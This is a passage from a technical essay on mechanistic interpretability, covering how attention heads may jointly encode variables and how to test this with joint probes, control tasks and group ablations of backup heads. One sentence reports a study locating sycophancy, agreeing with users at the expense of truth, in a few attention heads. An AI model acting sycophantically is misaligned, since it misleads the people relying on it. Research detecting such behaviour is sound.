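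where $A^h_{t,s}$ is the ordinary attention weight. With two heads and invented gains, this gives:

| | Previous token | Two tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Factor 1 (gains 0.6 and 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Factor 2 (gains 0.1 and 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Factor 3 (gains 0.5 and 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the theory requires factor 1 to weight the previous token exactly twice as much as the token before that, the layer meets the requirement, although neither head has that ratio. The same two attention patterns also serve the other two factors. This second way for two heads to run three operations works because a head's output has many dimensions, so the head can apply a different gain to each factor.

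An unreadable attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a head has no precise function. It is also poor evidence about what the head encodes, because both heads in the table pass on some of factor 1 and a probe might well decode it from either.

### Replacing attention layers in language models

Nobody knows the true list of operations in a language model, so researchers have to estimate it. They usually train a replacement for an attention layer, built from many simple units of which only a few are active on any token, and then check how these units relate to the original heads.

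Anthropic's team reported several such attempts in 2025. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer model. Each transcoder uses 100,000 features to imitate one layer. Each feature reads one number at each position and moves it to later positions using its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns, much as in the formula for $E^f_{t,s}$. They also trained a version in which every feature had to use the pattern of a single head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

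They called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, which seems about right. The free version can reproduce the restricted one by giving all but one head a weight of zero, so some advantage was expected, and the informative part is the size of the gap. The comparison also tests only mixtures of existing attention patterns, the form of superposition assumed in Anthropic's 2024 toy model.

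Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few active features out of a large dictionary. They concatenated the value vectors of all the heads in a layer, then trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones for the same error. They take this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. If they are right, even a test of every head in one layer could miss part of a variable.

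Redundant copies could also explain this saving. If both layers hold a copy of the same word, a joint autoencoder can describe the two copies with one feature, while separate autoencoders need two. Duplicate copies are fairly likely here because the team chose layers 4 and 10 for their clear induction heads, the clearest in the model. The result fits redundant copies at least as well as it fits a computation that no single layer completes.

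### Counting the heads behind each unit

He and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a census. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, trains a new attention layer to predict the output of the original layer from the same input. The new layer has thousands of units that work like very narrow heads. Unit $u$ reads one number from every position, along a direction $w_u$, and takes a weighted sum:

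$$z_u(t) = \sum_s A^u_{t,s}\,(w_u \cdot x_s)$$

The unit then writes this number to the residual stream along its own single direction. At each position, only the units with the largest $z_u(t)$ contribute. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 heads per layer, a Lorsa layer has about 6,000 units, 64 of which are active on any token. Groups of 64 units share the same query and key weights, so a layer has only 96 independent attention patterns.

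To find the original heads behind a unit, they express the unit's output as a combination of the original heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens. This gives each head a share of the unit, and the shares add up to about one. They then count the fewest heads whose shares total more than 90%. Roughly half the units in Pythia-160M need one head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the remaining eighth need more than three. There is no clear trend from early to late layers.

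The main text of the same paper states that about 25% of the units involve several heads and cites the appendix for this, but by the appendix's criterion the figure should be about half. The 25% would match either the units with exactly two heads or those with three or more, but the paper does not explain it. The appendix is the better source because it states its criterion and gives the whole distribution.

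Even the more detailed count treats a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another as a two-head unit, the same as one with an even split. It also gives every unit equal weight, though He and colleagues report that most of their units are inactive. In one of their comparisons of training setups, the best replacement left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained.

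A variable may be easy to find in a single head even when a unit draws on two. For example, one Lorsa unit raises the score of "you" when an earlier passage suggests it, and it draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, both of which are induction heads. A probe on either head would probably detect that "you" came next, so this looks more like redundancy than like a variable that only the pair carries. The 90% count does not distinguish between these two cases.

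### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* keeps the model's architecture and splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs only a few subcomponents. It also requires that removing any combination of the others does little damage, even when an optimiser picks the combination to do as much damage as possible.

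The study applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. A layer's query matrix contains the queries of all six heads, so one subcomponent can read a single direction of the residual stream and send the result to several heads at different strengths. Most query and key subcomponents in the second layer (layer 1 in the study's numbering) had some weight in every head. The study rightly calls this only weak evidence of distributed computation, since the method does not restrict a subcomponent to one head. It therefore examines three behaviours in more detail.

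The first is attention to the previous token. Head 1 of this layer, a typical previous-token head, gives that token about 60% of its attention. In this head and several others, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent interact strongly at short distances, and both are needed on more than 96% of tokens. When the experimenters removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents made no visible difference. The heads appeared to read from mostly separate parts of the residual stream, although the measurements were close to what random matrices would give. If the heads do read from separate parts, they may share the behaviour because a single head could not carry all the information about the previous token. This would be a case of the dimension limit.

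The second behaviour is attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. It uses the same query subcomponent, paired with a key subcomponent that responds to these tokens. Nearly every head in the layer takes part, but at different distances. Some attend to such tokens a few positions back, while head 4 appears to attend to ones many positions back.

The third links a verb such as "is" or "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "it is unusual" or "there seems to be". It is crude, and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Head 3 does most of this, head 5 does a smaller part, and the other heads do almost none. This concentration is a useful check on the method, because it shows that the decomposition doesn't spread everything evenly over the layer.

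The removal experiment is the strongest evidence here, because it changes the model's own weights and affects several heads in the predicted way. But it shows that the heads share an input, which does not make them parts of one indivisible computation. Anyone who looked at head 1 alone would still have found previous-token attention. The paper does not call this superposition, a term it uses only for a layer that runs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over.

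The decomposition is also only partly faithful to the model. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, but keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model reached that level after roughly 8% to 12% of its training compute. The decomposition fails completely under a longer search for harmful combinations of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents.

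### Synergy between pairs of heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergy between pairs of heads from how the sizes of their outputs change from token to token. In several language models, they found the most synergy in the middle layers and more redundancy in the early and late layers. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Removing the more synergistic components damaged performance more than removing other components did.

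These findings don't extend to a named variable. Suppose a head writes +1 along some direction for "sat" and −1 for "ran". Its output has size 1 in both cases, so a measure based on size gives no information about the verb, although a linear probe could recover it perfectly. Similarly, if two heads each encode one bit by sign, the pair carries a full bit of synergistic information about the XOR of those bits, while both sizes stay constant. Conversely, sentence length or topic can make the sizes of two heads' outputs vary interdependently, whether or not the heads carry the variable under test. The ablation result shows that the model depends on the synergistic components, but it doesn't identify the information they carry.

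### Heads with clear roles, and spread that the method creates

Many heads can be understood individually. About half the units come mainly from one head, by He and colleagues' count. Their method also recovered finer versions of several kinds of head that earlier researchers had found one at a time, including induction heads and successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". Jermyn and colleagues found that their induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

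A head may also be hard to interpret because it does several jobs on its own. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviours. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of a long word, and attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps to measure line width. The activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters.

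Luger and colleagues point out that such a head does not imply superposition. A head outputs a vector and can write each behaviour in its own direction, where later layers can read it without using any other head's output. A neuron, by contrast, outputs a single number, so if it responds to three unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to determine which one occurred. The researchers have not established whether this head writes its behaviours in separate directions. Another of their heads copies whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question or a speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that this head has one general function that is hard to describe, although it appears to do many things.

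The spread that a decomposition finds can also come mostly from the method rather than the model. Suppose head 1 copies a name, head 2 marks the end of a clause, and the two often happen at the same token. A method that penalizes each active unit can reduce the penalty by merging both outputs into a single unit, which then appears to draw on two heads. The opposite error is also possible. Luger and colleagues note that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and autoencoders trained on attention outputs all build their features from single output directions. A head that can copy any word needs many directions, so these methods split one behaviour into many features, and a count such as He and colleagues' includes each feature separately. One useful control would be to run the same decomposition on a network whose operations are known to sit in single heads and measure how much spread it finds.

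Anthropic's two updates express different levels of confidence, mostly because they use different standards of proof. In 2025 Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had become more confident that superposition exists across both heads and layers. Their evidence is statistical, in that descriptions allowed to combine heads are more compact than those that are not. In May 2026 Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some operations involve several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They require a single worked-out case of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. They exclude a known group of heads that jointly determine where to break a line, because each head can be understood by itself. The previous-token behaviour in the 67-million-parameter model would probably be excluded for the same reason.

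Several heads often seem to contribute to one operation, at least in small models. The evidence so far doesn't show how often a layer carries a variable that every single-head test misses, which is the case that matters most here.

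## Decoding the variable from all heads together

To find out whether a layer carries such a variable, a researcher can train a single probe on all of the layer's heads at once. The probe's score means little without other scores to compare it with, so the probe is part of a five-step procedure that begins with the model's input.

### Changing the variable in the input

The researcher first changes V in the input and checks whether the output changes to match. In the cat sentence, she changes only "sat" to "ran" and checks whether the model now favours "ran" after the second "cat".

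If the model predicts different verbs for two versions of a sentence that both end in "cat", information about the verb must have reached the last token. Only attention moves information between positions, so if every head output at that token were the same in both versions, the prediction would be the same too. The head outputs there must therefore together carry V. The model's accuracy sets a minimum for how well V can be decoded from them. If the model gives the right verb the higher score on 90% of sentences, the rest of the network is already decoding V from these outputs with 90% accuracy. Failing to find V in any single head then shows that the tests were too weak or that the researcher tested the wrong layers.

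The output may also depend on something that changed along with V. For example, "ran on the mat" is slightly odder than "sat on the mat", so she should repeat the test with several pairs of verbs. The test also works outside language. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, replacing galaxy images with compact blobs of the same brightness cut the share of redshift variance the model explained from 0.931 to 0.556.

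If the output does not depend on V, the model may still encode V without using it. Probing is therefore still worthwhile, although V may be absent.

### Probing the layer's output and the residual stream

Next, she trains probes on the layer's full output and on the residual stream before and after the layer. The stream before the layer serves as a baseline, because an earlier layer may already have written the verb into it at the second "cat". A head that attends to its own position would then pass the verb on, and a probe would find V in that head even though the layer brought in nothing new.

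The layer's full output shows what score to expect from the heads together. A linear probe with weights $u$ on that output computes

$$\left(\sum_h z_h W_O^h\right) u = \sum_h z_h \left(W_O^h u\right)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the concatenated head outputs, with weights $W_O^h u$ for head $h$. Given enough data, a probe on the concatenated outputs should do at least as well as one on the layer's output. If it does worse, the probe was not trained properly. In the 2017 transformer, the concatenated outputs are as long as the layer's output, so the output matrix is square. If that matrix is also invertible, a linear probe can extract the same information from either. The concatenated outputs are still more useful because they keep the heads separate, so a researcher can leave some out.

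Probe accuracy can differ a lot between the heads' combined output and the residual stream. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. This makes sense because the dictionary form is a property of the word itself, and the word is in the stream from the start, so no head needs to copy it from another position. A low score on all the heads together may only mean that V reaches this position by another route.

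### Probing the concatenated head outputs

The third step is the joint probe. An early version appears in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether attention reflects grammar in BERT, a 2018 language model with 144 heads. The task was to find the word that each word depends on. For example, a direct object depends on its verb. In the single-head test, each head's answer was the word it attended to most. The best head was right for 34.5% of words, while always choosing the next word to the right was correct for 26.3%.

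They then trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads. Writing $A^h_{i,j}$ for the attention that head $h$ pays from word $i$ to word $j$, the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_h w_h A^h_{i,j} + u_h A^h_{j,i}\right)$$

This probe has only two weights per head and reached 61%. A version whose weights depended on pretrained word vectors for the two words reached 77%. The same version scored 30% on a BERT whose weights were random except for its embeddings. A small network given the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58%.

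Clark and colleagues concluded that BERT's knowledge of syntax is distributed across heads. The gap between a single head's 34.5% and the joint probe's 61% overstates how distributed it is, because only the joint probe was trained and could use attention in both directions. A fairer comparison would fit the same formula to one head at a time. Much of the spread also comes from different heads tracking different syntactic relations. One head found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, and another found the noun for 94.3% of determiners such as "the". "Syntax" here covers many variables, and several of them are easy to find in a single head.

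In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for whether a statement is true. They trained a probe on every head's output at the last token of the prompt, in six language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They then kept the best head in each layer and averaged those heads' probe scores over all layers. The average predicted truth better than the single layer that had looked best in training.

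They also asked how much better a weighted average could do. Let $d$ list how far each score shifts on average between true and false statements, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the scores within each class. The signal-to-noise ratio for weights $w$, and the weights that maximise it, are

$$\text{SNR}(w) = \frac{|w^\top d|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}, \qquad w^\star = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Fitting the weights to data in this way gave a small gain over equal weights, which kept at least 91.7% of the ratio. The two differed by at most 0.72 points in AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random false statement above a random true one.

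Signals that pool across layers would produce this result, but the design could easily miss synergy. In the earlier example, one head carries $V+N$ and another carries $N$. When one probe receives both readings, $d = (2, 0)$, and the formula yields weights of almost exactly 1 and −1 (with a trace of extra noise to make $\Sigma$ invertible). The second head gets a large weight even though its own reading does not shift with $V$. Guo and colleagues kept only the head in each layer that best predicted truth by itself, so they would probably have discarded such a head before combining the rest.

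Averaging can also destroy a signal. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) used attention to detect hallucinations in models that describe images, and averaging the heads of each layer lowered the detection score in every setting. This is compatible with the result from Guo and colleagues, who averaged the outputs of trained probes, all oriented so that higher means false. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* averaged raw attention measurements, so a rise in one head could cancel a fall in another.

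A joint probe also needs far more data than a probe on one head. Take the 64 weak heads from before, each of which shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, and suppose each output has 64 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 inputs. Suppose too that the noise is independent and equally large in all of them, and that the probe weights each input by the difference between its "sat" and "ran" averages. With $p$ inputs and $n$ training sentences, half for each verb, its accuracy on new sentences is roughly

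$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4p/n}}\right)$$

where $\Delta^2 = 64 \times 0.3^2 = 5.76$. The term $4p/n$ comes from errors in the estimated averages. With 400 training sentences the probe reaches 66%, with 4,000 it reaches 82%, and with 40,000 it comes within a point of the ideal 88%. A disappointing joint score may therefore mean only that the researcher had too few sentences.

### Leaving each head out and refitting

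In the fourth step, she removes one head from the input, trains a new probe on the rest, and repeats this for every head. The outcome depends on how the heads hold V:

- If one head holds V alone, removing it reduces accuracy to chance, and removing any other head changes nothing.
- If two heads hold copies, no single removal matters, though each of the two scores 100% alone.
- In the 64 weak heads with independent noise, no single removal matters much, and no head does well alone.
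- For $V+N$ and $N$, removing either head takes accuracy to chance or close to it, although neither is much use alone.

It may seem quicker to keep the joint probe and set one head's numbers to zero, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose two heads hold copies of V, and each reads 3 for "sat" and 1 for "ran". A joint probe could use the score

$$s = \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} - 2$$

which is +1 for "sat" and −1 for "ran". With $y_1$ set to zero, the scores become −0.5 and −1.5. The probe now answers "ran" every time, and head 1 looks indispensable. A probe refitted to head 2 would use $y_2 - 2$ and make no mistakes.

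Replacing $y_1$ with its average fixes this example but not the general problem. A third head beside $V+N$ and $N$ might hold a slightly noisy copy of $V$. The joint probe relies on the exact difference between the first two heads and gives the third almost no weight. If the researcher then replaces $N$ with its average, the old probe drops to 54%, but a refitted probe uses the third head and stays near 100%. The refitted probe's score reflects the information that remains, whereas the old probe's score depends on which heads it used before the replacement.

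Trained heads often overlap in this way. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted each head's keys from those of five other heads and recovered 76% of the variance on average. With random weights, one head's keys predicted less than 5% of the variance in another's. Queries and values also became more predictable as the study used more heads to predict them. The study did not test head outputs, which also depend on where each head attends.

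*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each head by setting all the other heads to zero and applying a probe trained beforehand, without refitting it. A low score could mean that the head carries no information about how hard a problem is, or only that the probe relies on other heads.

The probe's coefficients have the same weakness. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) found that about 5% of heads had high coefficients in a classifier trained on all of them, and the same heads ranked highest across 100 random seeds. Yet on Mistral, one of the models tested, the vast majority of heads did well on their own. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), a lasso probe, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, never selected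 the same head on all four datasets. The signal may be in different heads for different questions, or the lasso may have selected almost arbitrarily among similar heads, as it tends to do. Refitting without the selected heads would help distinguish these explanations.

### Adding heads one at a time

In the last step, she starts with one head, adds the others one by one, refits each time, and plots accuracy against the number of heads. She should do this in many random orders. For a layer of 64 heads and ideal probes, the average accuracy over random orders would be:

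| How the heads hold V | 1 head | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized: one head | 51% | 63% | 75% | 100% |
| Redundant: two copies | 52% | 72% | 88% | 100% |
| Pooled: 64 weak heads, independent noise | 56% | 73% | 80% | 88% |
| Synergistic: $V+N$ and $N$ | 50% | 54% | 63% | 100% |
| Synergistic: XOR, linear probe | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Synergistic: XOR, nonlinear probe | 50% | 53% | 62% | 100% |

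Up to 16 heads, the average curves for two copies and for weak signals are almost the same, but the individual curves are very different. With two copies, each curve stays at 50% until the first copy is added and then jumps to 100%, so only the average is smooth. With weak signals, every curve rises gradually. Plotting the curve for each order as well as the average is therefore important for telling the two cases apart.

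Adding heads in order of their individual scores, best first, gives another useful curve. For a localized or redundant variable, the curve reaches 100% with the first head. For $V+N$ and $N$, it starts at 54% and stays there until $N$ is added. That may happen near the end, because $N$ alone scores at chance. Choosing the head that most improves the joint score at each step would add $N$ right after $V+N$. This method doesn't work for the XOR, because neither of its heads improves the score without the other.

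In practice, these curves usually flatten early. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) used attention measurements from many heads to predict whether an answer was right, adding the measurements five layers at a time from the last layer backwards. The score rose at first, then levelled off well before all the layers were included. *AggTruth* (2025), another method for detecting hallucinations, did best with at least about half of the heads, but 10–20% were enough for some tasks and occasionally beat the full set.

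Weak heads with shared noise also produce a plateau, as the earlier calculation showed, so a plateau does not prove that the remaining heads hold copies. When decoding from a few heads works better than decoding from all of them, the extra inputs probably add more estimation error than signal.

Information can also be localized. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) probed every head of a model for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and found the signal concentrated in a small number of middle-layer heads.

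### When a linear probe is not enough

If the output follows V but a well-trained linear probe fails on all the heads together, V may be at another site or in a nonlinear combination of heads. A nonlinear probe, such as a small MLP or a linear probe that also receives products of its inputs, can test the second possibility. With 4,096 inputs there are more than eight million pairwise products, so it is better to first identify the variables that V is suspected to depend on. For agreement between a noun and a verb, the researcher can train one probe for the noun's number and another for the verb's, then give a third probe the two outputs and their product.

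A nonlinear probe may compute V itself. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks. The input contained three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. One task required the remainders of $a$ and $b$ after division by fixed numbers, and the other required those of $a$ and $c$. Linear probes after the attention layer decoded the two remainders that the current task required, but not the third. Nonlinear probes reliably decoded all three. The task didn't require the third remainder, so the probe probably computed it from information about the original number that remained after the attention layer.

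### Could the joint probe be doing the work?

Even a linear probe with 4,096 inputs and 400 training sentences can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the heads encode the variable. Accuracy on new sentences is better evidence, but it can also mislead if those sentences share words or phrasing with the training sentences.

A probe can reasonably add up the heads' outputs, since the attention layer does the same. Memorising is a more serious concern. If most of the "dog" sentences in the data happen to contain "ran", a probe that detects "dog" would score above chance on the verb without any information about it.

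Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained an identical probe to predict it. The probe can only succeed by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

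$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The MLP could have reached nearly all of its accuracy by memorising, although this does not prove that it did.

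A comparison between a joint probe and the best head should use selectivity, which is accuracy on V minus accuracy on the control task. If the best head scores 60% on V and 52% on the control task, and the joint probe scores 85% and 75%, accuracy on V rises by 25 points but selectivity rises only from 8 to 10. The joint probe's greater capacity could therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy.

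Control tasks are also flawed, because a high control score cannot be attributed entirely to the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on the control task, although the study's other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the representation already contains the word's identity, which determines the answer to the control task. Barez and colleagues still include selectivity among the standard methods in their survey, and it does seem useful for comparing probes on the same data, which is the comparison required for a joint probe.

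Shuffling V across sentences is a simpler control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and used the average as a baseline. Each shuffle requires repeating the whole procedure, including any choice of heads. With 400 test sentences, the best of 64 heads that carry no information about V will score about 56% by luck, and shuffling reveals this if the researcher picks the best head again each time. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs match or beat the real score, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$. Ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.09, so a significance test needs a hundred or more.

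An ordinary shuffle breaks every link between V and the text, so beating it doesn't show that a probe detects the verb rather than something that accompanies it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced this problem with probes that predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study also shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average. For the cat sentence, the equivalent would be to shuffle the verbs among sentences about the same animal.

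It is better still to remove the benefit of memorising by making every animal and place occur equally often with each verb. The researcher can also train the probe on some sentence templates and test it on others. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) split their data in a similar way in *Inside the Loop*. Each prompt contained one random puzzle and five questions about it. For their main results, they kept all five questions on the same side of the split, so no test puzzle appeared in the training data.

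Regularisation limits what the probe can memorise in the first place. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ holds the activations, $Y$ the labels and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The best $\lambda$ depends on the number of inputs, so the researcher should choose it separately for each set of heads, using only training sentences. Hewitt and Liang found that reducing their MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

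Probing an untrained network shows how much of the score doesn't depend on the network's training. With random weights, a head typically spreads its attention over many words, so a trace of the verb ends up in every head output, and a joint probe may well find it. If the score on the untrained network is high, the trained network's score cannot be credited to training, though training may still have added something. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored almost the same on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6 versus 31.4).

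A researcher can use random features to test whether the joint probe is more accurate only because it has more inputs. She can add 4,032 random numbers to the best head's 64, so that both probes have 4,096 inputs. The joint probe should still be more accurate if the other heads contribute something. She can also train probes on many random draws of 64 numbers from the whole layer and compare them with probes trained on each head's 64 numbers. If the probes from random draws are usually at least as accurate as the best head's probe, the signal is spread over the layer. If the best head's probe is much more accurate, most of what a probe of that size can find is in that head.

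## Ablating heads in groups

A joint probe can show that the heads of a layer encode V together, but testing whether the model uses V there requires an intervention. Removing one head at a time can miss heads that matter, so researchers remove several at once and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing each head alone.

### Why removing one head may change little

In the earlier example of redundancy, two heads both wrote the verb on every sentence. A duplicate head can also be inactive in the intact model. Suppose two induction heads in successive layers could each copy the verb at the second "cat", but the later one does so only if the residual stream does not yet favour any next word. In the intact model, only the earlier head, called the primary, copies the verb, so removing the later head, called its backup, changes nothing. Removing the primary also changes nothing,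 because the backup then copies the verb instead.

This kind of takeover is one form of self-repair, in which later components change to make up for an ablated one. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2023 paper that mapped how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, reported the first backup heads. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then tested factual statements, found compensation after removing whole layers, and named it the Hydra effect.

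Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect (DE), which is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token if nothing later in the network reacts to it. Self-repair is the part of the expected loss that does not occur:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

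If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

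Some of this repair needs no other head at all. Layer normalisation, which the formulas in the first section left out, divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The factor falls to $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

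$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The choice of replacement also affects how often the factor falls. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the factor fell 91% of the time when the replacement came from other text and every time when the replacement was zero. Rescaling at the end of the network multiplies every score by the same amount, so it can shrink the measured damage but cannot change which token scores highest.

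*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes another mechanism. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers a word's score when earlier components predict the word and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head attends to "love" and makes a second "love" less likely. If a researcher removes a head that copies a word, the suppressing head lowers that word's score by less, which offsets part of the removal's effect.

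Low damage from a single ablation therefore does not show that another head holds a copy of V. Rescaling can compensate for the ablation without a second copy, and so can a suppressing head that stops opposing the ablated head's effect.

### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* studied the task with the best-documented backup heads. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it. The usual measure is the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

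Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a margin of 2.57 in the intact model. They then removed the three name movers, the eight backups known from earlier work, and all eleven together:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three heads that do most of the copying reduces the margin by about a tenth. Removing the backup heads as well produces a reduction 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. For random groups of the same size, the joint reduction roughly equals the sum of the individual ones. Someone who tested heads one at a time would have concluded that none of the eleven mattered much.

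Even the joint ablation leaves half the margin, and the model still prefers the right name on 71% of prompts. Other components must therefore contribute. The direct contributions to the margin suggest how much:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.17, so about half of the compensation comes from heads not listed as backups. Copy suppression probably explains most of that half, since McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair in this task to two copy-suppression heads.

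To check whether the backups' reaction matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the model depends on the reaction, but it doesn't show which property of the names these heads pass on. Swapping the names' positions could test that.

### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

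Gong and colleagues' method looks for heads that become more important once a known primary set is missing. Write $S$ for the primary set, $u$ for a candidate head, and $z_A$ for the model's scores over the whole vocabulary after removing a set of heads $A$. Removing $u$ from the intact model changes the scores by

$$\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}$$

and removing it after $S$ changes them by

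$$\delta_{u \mid S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

The method turns each list of changes into a single size. If $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gives to token $i$, the size of a change $v$ is its variance over the vocabulary, averaged over prompts:

$$E(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Adding the same number to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and this measure ignores such a shift. It also gives little weight to tokens the model considers very unlikely. The score for head $u$ is then the growth in its effect:

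$$\text{growth}_u = E(\delta_{u \mid S}) - E(\delta_u)$$

The subtraction filters out heads that were already important, because a head that matters equally before and after $S$ is removed has zero growth. An idle backup head has large growth, because its effect is almost zero before $S$ is removed and large afterwards.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable without the second condition. Their proof constructs a small model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is not, let $a_b$ be the activation of $b$, and let $w$ be the change in scores that produces the right answer. The model computes

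$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

Head $n$ does not appear in the formula, and both heads have activation 1. The argument then has three steps:

1. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and neither does removing $n$.
2. The derivative of the scores with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also zero, as it is for $n$. The two heads now agree in activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score built from these three measurements must rank them equally.
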